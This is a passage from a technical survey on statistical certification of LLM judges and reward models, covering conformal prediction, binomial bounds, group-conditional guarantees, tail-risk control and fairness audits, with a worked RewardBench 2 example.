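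Badshah and colleagues compared their own version of this method with SCOPE on MT-Bench at a 10% target. Their version accepted 17–23% of pairs, while SCOPE accepted 25–54%. Part of the gap comes from the confidence scores. Five simulated annotators choosing between two responses can agree at only three levels (three, four or five out of five), which left only three possible thresholds. The guarantees also differ, since *Trust or Escalate* has a high-probability guarantee, while SCOPE has a weaker guarantee on average, which does not hold in general.

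In August 2026, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad moved to a high-probability bound in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. Their judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is below a threshold, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the judge's confidence is then below a second threshold, the system abstains.

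For a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, the number of errors among accepted verdicts is again binomial, and the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid. But the main version of the method searches all pairs of thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts while its bound is at most α. This creates the same selection problem as certifying the best of many reward models on one sample. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a version with a union bound over all pairs. With 1,000 distinct values for each threshold, there are a million pairs, and a 10% target requires at least 160 accepted verdicts without an error, instead of 29 for a single pair fixed in advance. A developer could avoid most of this increase by choosing a short sequence of threshold pairs on separate data.

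Web search greatly increased the number of accepted verdicts. With an 8-billion-parameter judge and a 20% target error rate, the accepted share on one set of questions rose from 7% to 82%. The average error over 100 random splits was at or below the target in every configuration, but testing a high-probability guarantee would require counting the splits on which the error exceeded the target.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a choice among 5, 10 or 20 responses. It uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist that, at least 90% of the time, contains the response people prefer. The system then accepts the judge's choice from the shortlist if that response scores far enough above the others. Fixed-sequence testing limits the error rate to 10% among accepted cases where the shortlist contains the preferred response.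 Li and colleagues multiply the two 90% rates to get a guarantee of 81% agreement with people.

This combination requires an extra assumption. The shortlist's 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, but the 81% guarantee covers only accepted cases. If the system accepts half of the cases and all the shortlist's failures are among them, the shortlist succeeds on only 80% of accepted cases, and the combined guarantee drops to 72%. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the shortlist becomes more reliable as confidence rises. They support the assumption with experiments, but the 81% guarantee depends on it and so is not distribution-free.

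With ten responses to choose from, the two-stage method met the 81% target on 90% to 97% of 1,000 random splits, compared with 48% to 79% for single-stage methods, which have no shortlist. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker monotonicity, because confidence and accuracy are less closely related when there are many responses. That explanation is incomplete, since fixed-sequence testing remains valid without monotonicity and its guarantee should have held for the single-stage methods too.

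Some of the single-stage results are also inconsistent. For one judge, agreement averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. At most a third of the splits could then have reached 81%, but the reported share is 53.8%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a shortlist is necessary for a valid guarantee.

### Controlling the worst outcomes

A reward model can satisfy a bound on average loss and still make rare but serious errors. Suppose one model's predicted ratings are off by 0.4 points on every response, while a second model's are exact on 90% of responses and off by 4 points on the rest. Both have an average error of 0.4 points, but on the worst tenth of responses, the average error is 0.4 points for the first model and 4 points for the second.

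Conformal tail risk control limits this kind of average, for example by bounding the mean loss over the worst share τ of cases. This quantity is called the conditional value at risk, and it equals the smallest value over all c of

c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/τ,

where L is the loss. For any c that the developer fixes in advance, the expression is at least as large as the tail average. An upper bound on the mean of max(L − c, 0) therefore gives an upper bound on the tail average, and the methods for graded losses can supply it.

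For example, suppose a developer has 1,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 and wants to bound the average error in the worst tenth. The developer sets c to 1 point and finds that the part of each error above 1 point averages 0.02 points. With δ = 5%, the kl bound puts the true average of this excess at no more than 0.045 points. Dividing by τ = 10% gives 0.45, so the average error in the worst tenth is at most 1.45 points. Without the allowance for sampling error, the figure would be 1.2 points. Dividing by τ magnifies that allowance tenfold, so guarantees about very small tails need large samples.

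A developer can use the same bound to set a threshold. Suppose a reward model filters responses, and people have rated how harmful each calibration response is. The loss is the harm rating if the filter approves the response and 0 otherwise. Making the filter stricter never raises any of the losses, so it never raises the tail average either. The developer can therefore relax the filter step by step as long as the bound stays below the limit.

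For losses of 0 or 1, a tail bound adds nothing to a bound on the error rate. If 4% of verdicts are wrong, the worst 5% of cases contain all of them, so the average loss over that 5% is 80%. A developer who wants to distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones needs labels that record how serious each mistake is.

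## Guarantees for several listed groups at once

A reward model can be certified as meeting a target for average error even if its error rate is much higher on one group of cases. For example, a model that misranks 5% of general chat pairs and 30% of medical pairs has an overall error rate of 7.5% if medical pairs make up a tenth of the total. If it misranks 75 pairs in a sample of 1,000, the 95% upper bound on its overall error rate is 9.0%, which meets a 10% target.

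*VERA* (2026) adapts an LLM judge to new preference data. The method improved an 8-billion-parameter judge on five of the six domains in RewardBench 2, but average accuracy on the sixth, Safety, fell from 81.4% to 50.4%. That fall alone would lower an unweighted average over the six domains by only about 5 points, and the gains in the other domains offset at least part of it.

### Separate calibration for each group

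A developer can instead calibrate each group on its own labelled cases (Mondrian calibration). Before looking at the calibration labels, the developer lists groups that don't overlap, then sorts the cases into them and runs the chosen method once per group. If the calibration cases are independent draws, the cases within a group are independent draws from that group, so the earlier results apply to each group with its own number of cases in place of n.

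Separate calibration helps most when one group has unusually large errors. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines prediction intervals for the future test results of people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. The target coverage was 90%, but intervals from a shared calibration covered only 82.5% of visits by the patients with the most severe symptoms. More data would not fix this, because even a precisely estimated shared interval would be too narrow for that group.

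With a 95% target, any group with fewer than 19 cases gets an infinitely wide interval. Zhong and colleagues considered that useless to a doctor and used the largest observed error instead, which gives less than 95% coverage. Coverage for patients with two copies of the high-risk APOE4 gene variant then fell to 58%. They raised it to 93% by pooling calibration errors from several rounds of training and never letting a group's interval be narrower than the shared one. These intervals were about 1.6 times as wide as the shared ones.

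Thresholds can also be unstable in groups well above the minimum size. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted how 4,591 Americans answered a five-option question about the expected impact of AI. They divided the respondents into 12 groups by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration cases in each, and set a coverage target of 90%. With one shared threshold and their best prediction model, the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points over 100 random splits. Using a separate threshold for each group widened the gap to 14.7 points and made the prediction sets slightly larger.

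This result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees each group at least 90% coverage on average over calibration sets. Averaged over the splits, separate calibration raised coverage for Black college graduates, the worst-covered group, from 86.7% to 92.5%. But when a threshold is computed from only 32 cases, its coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with less than 1 point when it is computed from all 1,383 calibration cases.

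The test groups were just as small, which adds more noise. By a rough calculation, the measured gap would exceed 10 points even if every group's true coverage were exactly 90%. Rafe and Das reduced the gap to 13.3 points by moving each group's threshold towards the shared one, moving the smallest groups' thresholds the most. The adjusted thresholds no longer guarantee coverage for each group.

### Making all the statements hold together

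Mondrian calibration gives J separate guarantees, and any of them can fail. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate threshold for each group to decide when a fast model may answer instead of a model that reasons at length. The guarantee holds for each group separately, with no correction for the number of groups. The paper's main method uses a normal approximation, so the individual guarantees are not exact at small sample sizes.

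By the union bound, the chance that at least one guarantee fails is at most the sum of the individual chances of failure, so the developer can make all J guarantees hold at once by testing each group at level δ/J. If each group also needs its own abstention threshold, the developer can use fixed-sequence testing at level δ/J within each group, as Priye and colleagues do.

The shares of δ can be unequal, as long as the developer fixes them before seeing the certification sample. With five groups and δ = 5%, a developer who expects one group to come close to failing could sensibly give that group 3% and the other four 0.5% each. When Priye and colleagues estimated the best split from a separate planning sample, the share of traffic they could certify rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

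The correction requires few extra labels per group when no errors are found. With a 10% target and 95% confidence, one group needs 29 error-free cases, six groups need 46 each, and 50 groups need 66 each. If the true error rate is 10%, each additional case multiplies the probability of an error-free record by 0.9. The 37 extra cases per group therefore make such a record about 50 times less likely, as the correction for 50 groups requires. The total number of labels still grows from 29 for one group to 3,300 for 50.

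### The chance of obtaining a certificate

Most groups will contain some errors, so a developer needs to know how likely each one is to pass. In September 2026, Priye and colleagues named this probability certificate availability. They compute it from the binomial distribution, as in the earlier calculation for a single model. With a 10% target, δ = 5% and a true error rate of 5%, each group needs 179 cases for an 80% chance of passing if it is the only group, 287 if there are five groups, 450 if there are 50 and 600 if there are 500. These numbers count only accepted cases, so a system that abstains half the time needs about twice as many labels.

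If the true error rate in each of the 50 groups is 9% instead of 5%, the requirement rises from 450 cases per group to 13,407, because the developer has to distinguish 9% from 10%, a gap of one percentage point instead of five. Random variation in an observed error rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a gap one-fifth as wide needs about 25 times as many cases. The actual increase is about thirtyfold, partly because error counts vary more at 9% than at 5%. Adding groups only requires stronger evidence against the same 10% rate, and the number of cases needed per group grows roughly with the logarithm of J. Lowering the error rate from 9% to 8% will usually save far more labels than halving the number of groups.

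If each of the 50 groups has an 80% chance of getting a certificate, ten will fail to get one on average, and the chance that all 50 succeed is about one in 70,000. Raising that chance to 80% requires roughly twice as many cases in each group.

If the developer samples traffic at random, collecting 450 cases from a group that makes up 1% of it requires labeling about 45,000 cases. Drawing a fixed number of cases at random from each group requires fewer labels, and is valid because each bound concerns only one group.

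Priye and colleagues also measured how separate certificates for each group change the share of cases a system can act on. They tested existing systems, none of which was a reward model. With 80% accuracy required and δ = 10%, an agent that calls software tools could act on 79% of cases under a single certificate and 41% under separate certificates for four tool categories. Adding groups can also increase the share. For a film recommender, it rose from 65% with one group to 79% with two, because the easier group could use a more lenient threshold. It fell to 47% with 18 groups.

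Merging small groups can restore some of the lost certificates, but a merged group may not be meaningful to users. A hospital that asks about medical prompts, for example, would have little use for a bound on medical and travel prompts combined. When Priye and colleagues tested merging on the task of sorting requests to a digital assistant, allowing only merges within the same topic, instead of any merges, reduced the certified share of traffic by 17 to 25 percentage points.

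### Falling back on a larger group

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) presents HG-CRC, a method intended to keep accepting answers in groups that are too small to certify. It arranges the groups in a tree. The root contains all cases, the next level divides them by subject, and the lowest level divides each subject into easy, medium and hard questions. Each node gets its own threshold from a Clopper–Pearson bound at level δ divided by the number of nodes.

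For a new case, the system starts with the most specific group and accepts the answer if the model's confidence meets that group's threshold. Otherwise it tries the next larger group, and it abstains if the confidence meets none of the groups' thresholds.

A larger group therefore handles only the cases that its subgroups did not accept. These leftovers tend to be harder than the group as a whole, so HG-CRC calibrates the larger group's threshold on leftovers. But the guarantee then holds only for the leftovers combined, not for each subgroup's share. If a medical group is too small to certify, its cases pass to the root along with leftovers from other subjects. The root's overall error rate can be below α even if the medical answers it accepts are wrong far more often.

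Salem and colleagues tested language models on multiple-choice science questions, with α = 10% and δ = 5%. In one experiment, the calibration set contained equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, while half of the test questions were hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of 500 trials for Qwen3-4B and in 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Salem and colleagues describe the 47% in their introduction as a violation within groups, but it refers to the error rate over all accepted answers. With separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels, neither model's error rate exceeded 10% in any trial. If the error rate is at most α in every group, it is at most α in any mixture of them, so a group guarantee still holds when only the mixture changes.

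HG-CRC accepted far fewer answers than a single threshold did. With no change in the mixture, the share fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The error rate never exceeded 10% in 500 trials for either model, but most of this improvement came from accepting fewer answers. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to accept the same share of answers as HG-CRC, the worst group's error rate exceeded 10% in 1% to 2% of trials under both methods. But a developer without HG-CRC would not have known which share to aim for.

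The guarantee also has a gap. At each node, HG-CRC computes the bound for 100 thresholds and uses the most permissive one that passes, but the proof treats that threshold as if it had been chosen in advance. The union bound corrects for the number of nodes in the tree but not for the search over thresholds within each node.

Suppose two thresholds accept 29 and 1,000 calibration answers, and the true error rate is just above 10% at both. Each passes a test at the 5% level slightly less than 5% of the time, but at least one passes about 9% of the time, so a developer who takes the most permissive passing threshold will choose an unsafe one about that often. Fixed-sequence testing that starts with the stricter threshold keeps this chance below 5% and needs no extra labels.

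The single-threshold method in these experiments uses the same uncorrected search. Even when calibration and test questions had the same mixture, its error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to small calibration sets, but a Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. The uncorrected search is a more likely cause, as is random variation in the error rates measured on test questions.

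The version of HG-CRC in the main experiments also uses the same calibration cases at every level of the tree, which adds another error term to the guarantee. Salem and colleagues estimate this term at below 1% on average but 34% in the worst case on the science questions. Using separate cases for each level removes this term but does not correct for the search.

### A worked example on RewardBench 2

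RewardBench 2 has enough published detail to show how a simultaneous certificate for a reward model would work. The certificate requires more than a single overall score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives only one RewardBench 2 score per model in its main comparison, but Malik and colleagues list scores for each domain. In their 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 84.1%.

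In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct and three incorrect responses, and the reward model succeeds if it gives the correct response the highest score. We can therefore compute the number of errors in each domain from the domain's size and the model's accuracy on it. To get five bounds that all hold at once with 95% confidence, we compute each Clopper–Pearson bound at the 1% level.

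| Domain | Prompts | Errors | Error rate | 95% bound for this domain alone | Bounds that hold together at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 73 | 15.4% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 54 | 33.8% | 40.4% | 43.1% |
| Math | 183 | 41 | 22.4% | 28.1% | 30.4% |
| Safety | 450 | 15 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 8 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 3.5% |

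With a target error rate of 10%, the model passes in Safety and Focus. It fails in the other three domains, where even the observed error rates are above the target, so more prompts would be unlikely to help. Requiring all five bounds to hold simultaneously adds 2.7 percentage points to the bound in the smallest domain and 0.6 in the largest.

The error counts come from rounded percentages, so they could be slightly off. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page has results for individual prompts, and about 2% of its entries give fractional credit for tied scores. A formal certificate should use the individual results and a fixed rule for ties.

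These error rates are also per prompt, not per pairwise comparison. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each prompt into three comparisons, between the correct response and each incorrect one, and counts the prompt as correct only if the model gets all three right. A failed prompt therefore contains one to three wrong comparisons, so the model's 33.8% error rate on precise instructions means it got between 11.3% and 33.8% of comparisons wrong. The upper bounds also hold for the pairwise error rates, since these cannot be higher than the per-prompt rates in the table.

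The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Its score is a weighted combination of two measures. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and the second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The published score of 81.2% therefore does not give an error count that we could put into a binomial bound.

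Researchers often treat Ties separately for this reason. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves it out, and *VERA* replaces the score with a choice of one response, so its results can't be compared with the published ones. A developer with results for individual prompts could certify the first measure alone, counting a prompt as an error if any incorrect answer scores at least as high as a correct one. With six groups and no errors in 102 prompts, the upper bound on the error rate would be 4.6%.

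For the other five domains, someone who had chosen this model in advance could write:

"We fixed the model, the five domains and the scoring rule before looking at the results. We treat the prompts in each domain as independent draws from the process that produced that domain. For prompts from that process, the rate at which the model fails to rank the correct response first among four is at most 19.6% in Factuality, 43.1% in Precise Instruction Following, 30.4% in Math, 5.9% in Safety and 3.5% in Focus. This method produces one or more false bounds among the five in at most 5% of samples."

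The first sentence would be false for anyone who picked the model because it led the rankings. Malik and colleagues evaluated over 100 reward models, so choosing the leader creates the same selection problem as certifying the best of many models on one sample. A union bound over 100 models and five domains requires testing each combination at the 0.01% level, which raises the Safety bound from 5.9% to 7.7%.

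The second sentence is an assumption, because the domains are curated task types, not random samples from any population of prompts. Malik and colleagues began with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after manual checks. They added constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" to the prompts for precise instruction following. For Focus, they had a language model rewrite prompts slightly to produce off-topic responses. The bounds therefore apply to prompts that the same process might have produced, which may not resemble the cases in use.

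The statement also gives no guarantee for parts of a domain. The Safety bound of 5.9% covers many kinds of request, and nearly all of the 15 errors could come from one of them.

None of the studies named so far publishes a finite-sample certificate for a reward model's error rates in several groups at once, although others may. Priye and colleagues and Salem and colleagues tested systems other than reward models, and RewardBench 2 reports accuracies without simultaneous bounds. Computing such bounds would require no new labels for a benchmark that already publishes individual results.

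## Overlapping, small and unlisted groups

A reward model can meet its target in every listed group and still miss it where two groups overlap. Suppose the test pairs are split equally among medical Spanish, medical English, general Spanish and general English. The model misranks 20% of the medical Spanish pairs, 20% of the general English pairs and none of the others. Its error rate is then 10% in each of the four listed groups (medical, general, Spanish and English), so certificates for those groups would not reveal the 20% error rate on medical Spanish pairs.

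The developer could list the combinations too, but their number grows quickly. A group definition can require, exclude or ignore each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups. With a 10% target and δ = 5%, a union bound over all of them requires at least 133 error-free cases in each group. But in a sample of 10,000, the groups that specify all ten attributes would average about ten cases each.

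People also notice some groups only after seeing the results. Suppose a model misranks 10% of pairs whatever their topic, and someone sorts 2,900 labelled pairs into 100 topics of 29 pairs each. About five topics will contain no errors. Anyone who treats one of those topics as if chosen in advance will get an upper bound of 9.8% on its error rate, which is below the true rate.

### The limit for individual inputs

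A guarantee for every input would remove the need to list groups, but no distribution-free method can provide one and remain useful. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If inputs vary continuously and a method's intervals contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α at every input, whatever the distribution, then the intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input.

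This is because a sample almost never contains the exact input. Suppose a method gives a certain response an interval from 3 to 5. Imagine a second population that is identical except that people always give a 1 to this response and to any response extremely close to it. A sample from the second population would almost certainly contain none of those responses, so the method would give the same interval and be wrong every time. To prevent this, the method must include the rating 1 with probability at least 1 − α, and the same argument applies to every other rating. On a continuous scale from 1 to 5, intervals with 90% coverage at every input would therefore have an average width of at least 3.6 points out of 4.

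Text is not continuous, so the theorem does not strictly apply to prompts and responses, but the argument still works for rare ones. If a response makes up one in a billion cases, a calibration set of 1,000 contains it with probability at most one in a million. A method that guarantees coverage for that response must therefore include every possible rating with probability at least 1 − α minus one in a million. Only inputs that recur often, such as a simple greeting with a stock reply, can have an informative guarantee of their own.

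### Protecting every group above a minimum size

A weaker aim is to protect every group that makes up at least a share p of all cases, however anyone defines it. Ordinary conformal prediction achieves this if the developer raises its coverage to 1 − αp. It then misses at most a share αp of all cases, so even if every miss falls into one group of size p, the miss rate in that group is at most αp/p = α. To protect every 5% group at 90% coverage, the developer needs an overall miss rate of 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, or 99.5% coverage. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, this makes intervals 1.7 times as wide as ordinary 90% intervals. The developer also needs at least 199 calibration cases, instead of 9, to get intervals narrower than the whole scale.

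Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. When no single input has a positive probability, the average length of the intervals is at least the smallest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

[(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] × L(1 − cαp),

where L(q) is the shortest average length that gives overall coverage q, for someone who knows the true distribution. The simple method corresponds to c = 1. A smaller c corresponds to giving some random cases an empty interval and the others an even wider one. This trick can reduce the average length by at most a share α, so in the example, the intervals must be at least 90% as long as the best possible intervals with 99.5% coverage.

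The proof shows that a method which protects every large group defined by inputs must also protect every large group defined by inputs and labels together. In a list of millions of rated responses drawn from a population, with no response repeated, the 5% with the most extreme ratings can be defined without mentioning ratings, by naming the responses one by one. A method that protects every 5% group in any population must therefore cover 90% of these cases when its data come from the list. A small sample from such a long list looks almost exactly like a sample from the original population, so the method must also cover 90% of the most extreme ratings there, which requires very wide intervals.

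The same problem applies to certificates for a fixed reward model. If the model misranks a share R of all pairs, and R is below p, a group containing a share p of all pairs could include every misranked pair and have an error rate of R/p. To certify an error rate of at most 10% in every group containing 5% of pairs, the developer must therefore show that R is at most 0.5%. This requires 598 pairs without an error, compared with 29 to certify an overall error rate of at most 10%.

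### Guarantees for a chosen class of groups

A developer can get more useful guarantees by limiting the class of groups. Barber and colleagues propose calculating a margin for each group in the class and giving a new case the widest margin among the groups that contain it. This protects every group in the class above the minimum size, but the intervals are useful only if the class is not too rich.

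Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the groups can split in every possible way. If each group consists of the points on one side of a flat boundary in d-dimensional space, the VC dimension is d + 1, or 4,097 for a reward model that represents each response by 4,096 numbers. They prove that when the VC dimension of such a class is at least 2n + 2, no method whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data can improve on the limit for arbitrary groups. In this example, the developer would again need 99.5% coverage with any sample of up to 2,047 cases. If the VC dimension is far below pn/(log n)², their method comes close to the best intervals of its kind.

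Using the widest margin often gives more coverage than necessary. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids this by fitting the thresholds for all groups together. The threshold for a response is a sum with one term for each group it belongs to, so a medical response in Spanish gets both the medical and the Spanish term. For each possible rating of the new response, the method adds its nonconformity score to the calibration scores and chooses the terms that minimise a loss over all n + 1 scores. The loss is 1 − α for each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold and α for each unit by which it falls short. The method keeps the rating if its score is at or below the fitted threshold.

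At the minimum, no small change to the medical term can reduce the loss. Raising that term saves 1 − α for each medical score above its threshold and costs α for each one below. These amounts balance when a share 1 − α of the medical scores lies below. The new case influenced the fit in the same way as the calibration cases, so by exchangeability, its score also lies at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. If the scores are continuous, the coverage in a group G is also at most

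1 − α + J/[(n + 1)P(G)],

where J is the number of groups and P(G) is the share of cases in G. With 20 groups, of which the smallest contains 5% of cases, coverage exceeds the target by at most 4 percentage points when n is 10,000. When n is 1,000, the limit is 40 points, so the theorem no longer rules out intervals that always cover the whole scale. The cost of a richer class is therefore wider intervals rather than missed coverage. Once the number of independent terms exceeds n, the fit passes through every score and the method returns every possible rating.

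The guarantee covers an overlap between groups only if the developer lists it. Separate terms for medical and Spanish responses don't guarantee coverage for medical responses in Spanish. The guarantee also holds when the mix of cases changes, as long as the chosen terms can express the change, but *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this requires precise knowledge of the changes to expect. For classes too rich to fit exactly, Gibbs and colleagues penalise complex thresholds. Coverage can then miss the target, but the method estimates by how much for each group or shift.

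These guarantees hold on average over calibration sets. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) proves high-probability versions for overlapping groups, but also assumes that the nonconformity scores have a smooth distribution. Its simpler algorithm, BatchGCP, fits one term per group to the calibration data alone. According to Gibbs and colleagues, the error in BatchGCP's guarantee shrinks with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes about 16 times as many cases. In their simulations, this kind of fit covered noticeably too few cases when there was one group for every 10 or 20 calibration cases.

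The second algorithm, BatchMVP, also requires correct coverage among cases that receive the same threshold. This rules out a method that returns the whole scale for 90% of cases and an empty set for the rest. The algorithm finds the combination of group and threshold where coverage is furthest from the target, giving more weight to common combinations, then shifts the threshold for those cases and repeats. In a simulation with 20 overlapping groups and 15,000 calibration cases, both algorithms came close to 90% coverage in every group.

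The theorem for BatchMVP gives a much weaker guarantee. With 20 groups, its worst-case formula requires more than 10¹⁸ calibration cases to keep coverage within 10 points of the target, even for a combination that contains every case. Jung and colleagues suggest using the number of rounds the algorithm actually needed, but this still gives no informative bound with 15,000 cases. A developer who wants a high-probability certificate for a short list of groups is better off with exact binomial bounds.

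Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, limit how unevenly misses are spread across inputs instead of protecting each group. They average the miss rate over a neighbourhood of each input and control the root mean square of these local rates, with an exact finite-sample guarantee. If the root mean square is at most 10%, then on average over calibration sets, at most a quarter of neighbourhoods have a miss rate above 20%. A 10% limit on the plain average would allow almost half of them to exceed 20%. The guarantee does not identify which neighbourhoods have high miss rates.

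### Certifying and flagging groups in an audit

An auditor may want to know where an existing model fails without changing its thresholds. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish two tasks. Certifying means bounding the error rate in every group so that all the bounds hold at once. Flagging means naming groups whose error rate exceeds a tolerance while limiting the expected share of flags that are false. They apply a weaker standard to flags because a false certificate does more harm than a false alarm. An audit can leave many groups neither certified nor flagged because they contain too few cases.

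The auditor certifies groups with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing n cases with replacement from the original sample. Each time, the auditor compares every group's error rate in the new sample with its rate in the original, adjusts the differences for group size and records the largest. The 95th percentile of these largest differences sets the margin for all groups. Overlapping groups share cases, so their error rates tend to rise and fall together. Unlike a union bound, the bootstrap accounts for this correlation.

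Small groups still get wide margins. Cherian and Candès recommend a scaling in which halving a group's size widens the margin by 41%, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below a minimum size, such as 1% of the sample, halving the size quadruples the margin.

Their main example is an audit of a conformal method with a 90% coverage target, using 4,000 simulated cases. Each case has a single input between 0 and 5, and the groups are all the intervals between multiples of 0.1. The 51 possible endpoints give 1,275 intervals. With 95% confidence, coverage is at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. This confidence level applies to the bounds for all the intervals simultaneously, so an auditor may look at the results before choosing which intervals to report.

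To flag groups, the auditor calculates a p-value for each one and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 48 groups and a 10% limit on false flags, this procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 10%/48, and flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. Cherian and Candès used it on COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with data on 6,781 people. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. An auditor of a reward model could use such flags to decide where to collect more labels.

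### Audits with large-sample guarantees

The Cherian–Candès audit is valid only asymptotically. In simulations with 100 or 200 cases, bounds that should have held simultaneously 90% of the time did so in 81% to 87% of trials, so at worst they failed almost twice as often as they should have. Cherian and Candès call this gap minimal. With 1,600 cases, the bounds held simultaneously in 88% to 91% of trials.

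For a finite list of groups, a union bound gives an exact guarantee. If one of the 1,275 intervals contains 800 cases and 720 of them are covered, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its coverage is 88.1% for that interval alone and 85.2% when all 1,275 bounds must hold together. The bootstrap is more useful for infinite collections, where a union bound is unavailable and other finite-sample methods tend to give wider margins.

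Exact bounds also work for groups that nobody listed in advance if the auditor splits the data. Cherian and Candès suggest this for flagging groups in very large collections. The auditor fits a decision tree to half of the data, treats each leaf as a group, and tests those groups on the other half. Binomial bounds on the second half, with a union bound over the discovered groups, are valid at any sample size. They are also valid if people find the groups by reading the errors in the first half.

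Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace resampling with a formula. To test a proposed set of differences between the groups' error rates and a target, they reweight the sample to produce exactly those differences while keeping the weights as equal as possible. They reject the proposed differences if this requires very unequal weights. They report more accurate coverage than the bootstrap and much shorter computing times. This guarantee is not finite-sample either, although the paper's subtitle includes the words "distribution-free certification". The rejection cutoff comes from a chi-squared distribution that is correct only as the sample grows, and the theory requires a finite list of groups, none of them vanishingly small.

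A more serious problem is that Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair if their test does not reject the hypothesis that all the differences are zero. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the only group audited has a true rate of 20%. With 20 cases from that group and a test at the 5% level, the model would pass about 79% of the time. Collecting more data would make the model less likely to pass. With a Clopper–Pearson bound, 20 cases could never certify a 10% error rate at 95% confidence. An auditor could repair the method by certifying a model only if the whole confidence region lies within a stated tolerance.

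### Groups that nobody can identify at use

Some groups can be identified in the calibration data but not when the model is in use. For example, annotators may record that they disagreed about a response, but a new response comes with no such record. The developer then cannot give the group its own threshold.

In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) instead learn hidden groups from the inputs, so that cases with similar patterns of error share calibration data. This reduced differences in coverage between patient groups in their experiments, but their finite-sample guarantee covers only the average over all cases.

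In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) showed how to protect such a group with a single threshold for all cases. They studied software that analyzes video of gallbladder operations and either confirms that the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to proceed safely or flags the case for another check. Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video. They call a video disputed if one expert judged the view sufficient but the panel's majority standard was not met. In the development data, 135 of the 495 videos with an insufficient view were disputed.

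They first set the threshold in the standard way, aiming to confirm at most 10% of insufficient videos on average. On 300 test videos, the software falsely confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient ones (10.5%). These included 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%) and 17 of the 199 others (9%). Software trained on experts' judgments tends to score disputed videos higher than videos every expert rejects, so disputed videos are more likely to pass the threshold.

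Xiang and colleagues prove that, under a simplified model of how panels are chosen, better software makes this worse. If the overall rate of false confirmations stays fixed, a more accurate score moves errors from clear videos to disputed ones. With a 10% overall rate and 27% of insufficient videos disputed, halving the false confirmation rate on clear videos from 6% to 3% raises the rate on disputed videos from 21% to 29%. The empirical evidence is weaker. Across 11 versions of the software, accuracy and false confirmations of disputed videos had a rank correlation of 0.89, but the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, the less accurate of two versions confirmed more disputed videos, contrary to the trend.

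Their solution is to start with a strict threshold and relax it only while an exact binomial test passes in every protected group, including the disputed videos. Each test can use the full δ, rather than δ divided by the number of groups, because an unsafe threshold has a true error rate above α in at least one group and can pass only if that group's test passes by mistake. Searching over thresholds requires no correction either, because the loss is monotone, as in risk-controlling prediction sets. A developer who will certify a fixed reward model only if all J groups pass can likewise test each group at level δ instead of δ/J.

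With this rule, the software falsely confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos. The 95% upper bound on the false-confirmation rate is 15%, so the test is too small to show that the true rate is below 10%. The rule also reduced the share of sufficient videos that the software confirmed in time, from 35% to 10%. The rule's finite-sample guarantee does not exactly cover the tested system, because Xiang and colleagues calibrated on scores from five separately trained models, videos from the same hospital are not independent, and the test data contained a smaller share of disputed videos than the development data.

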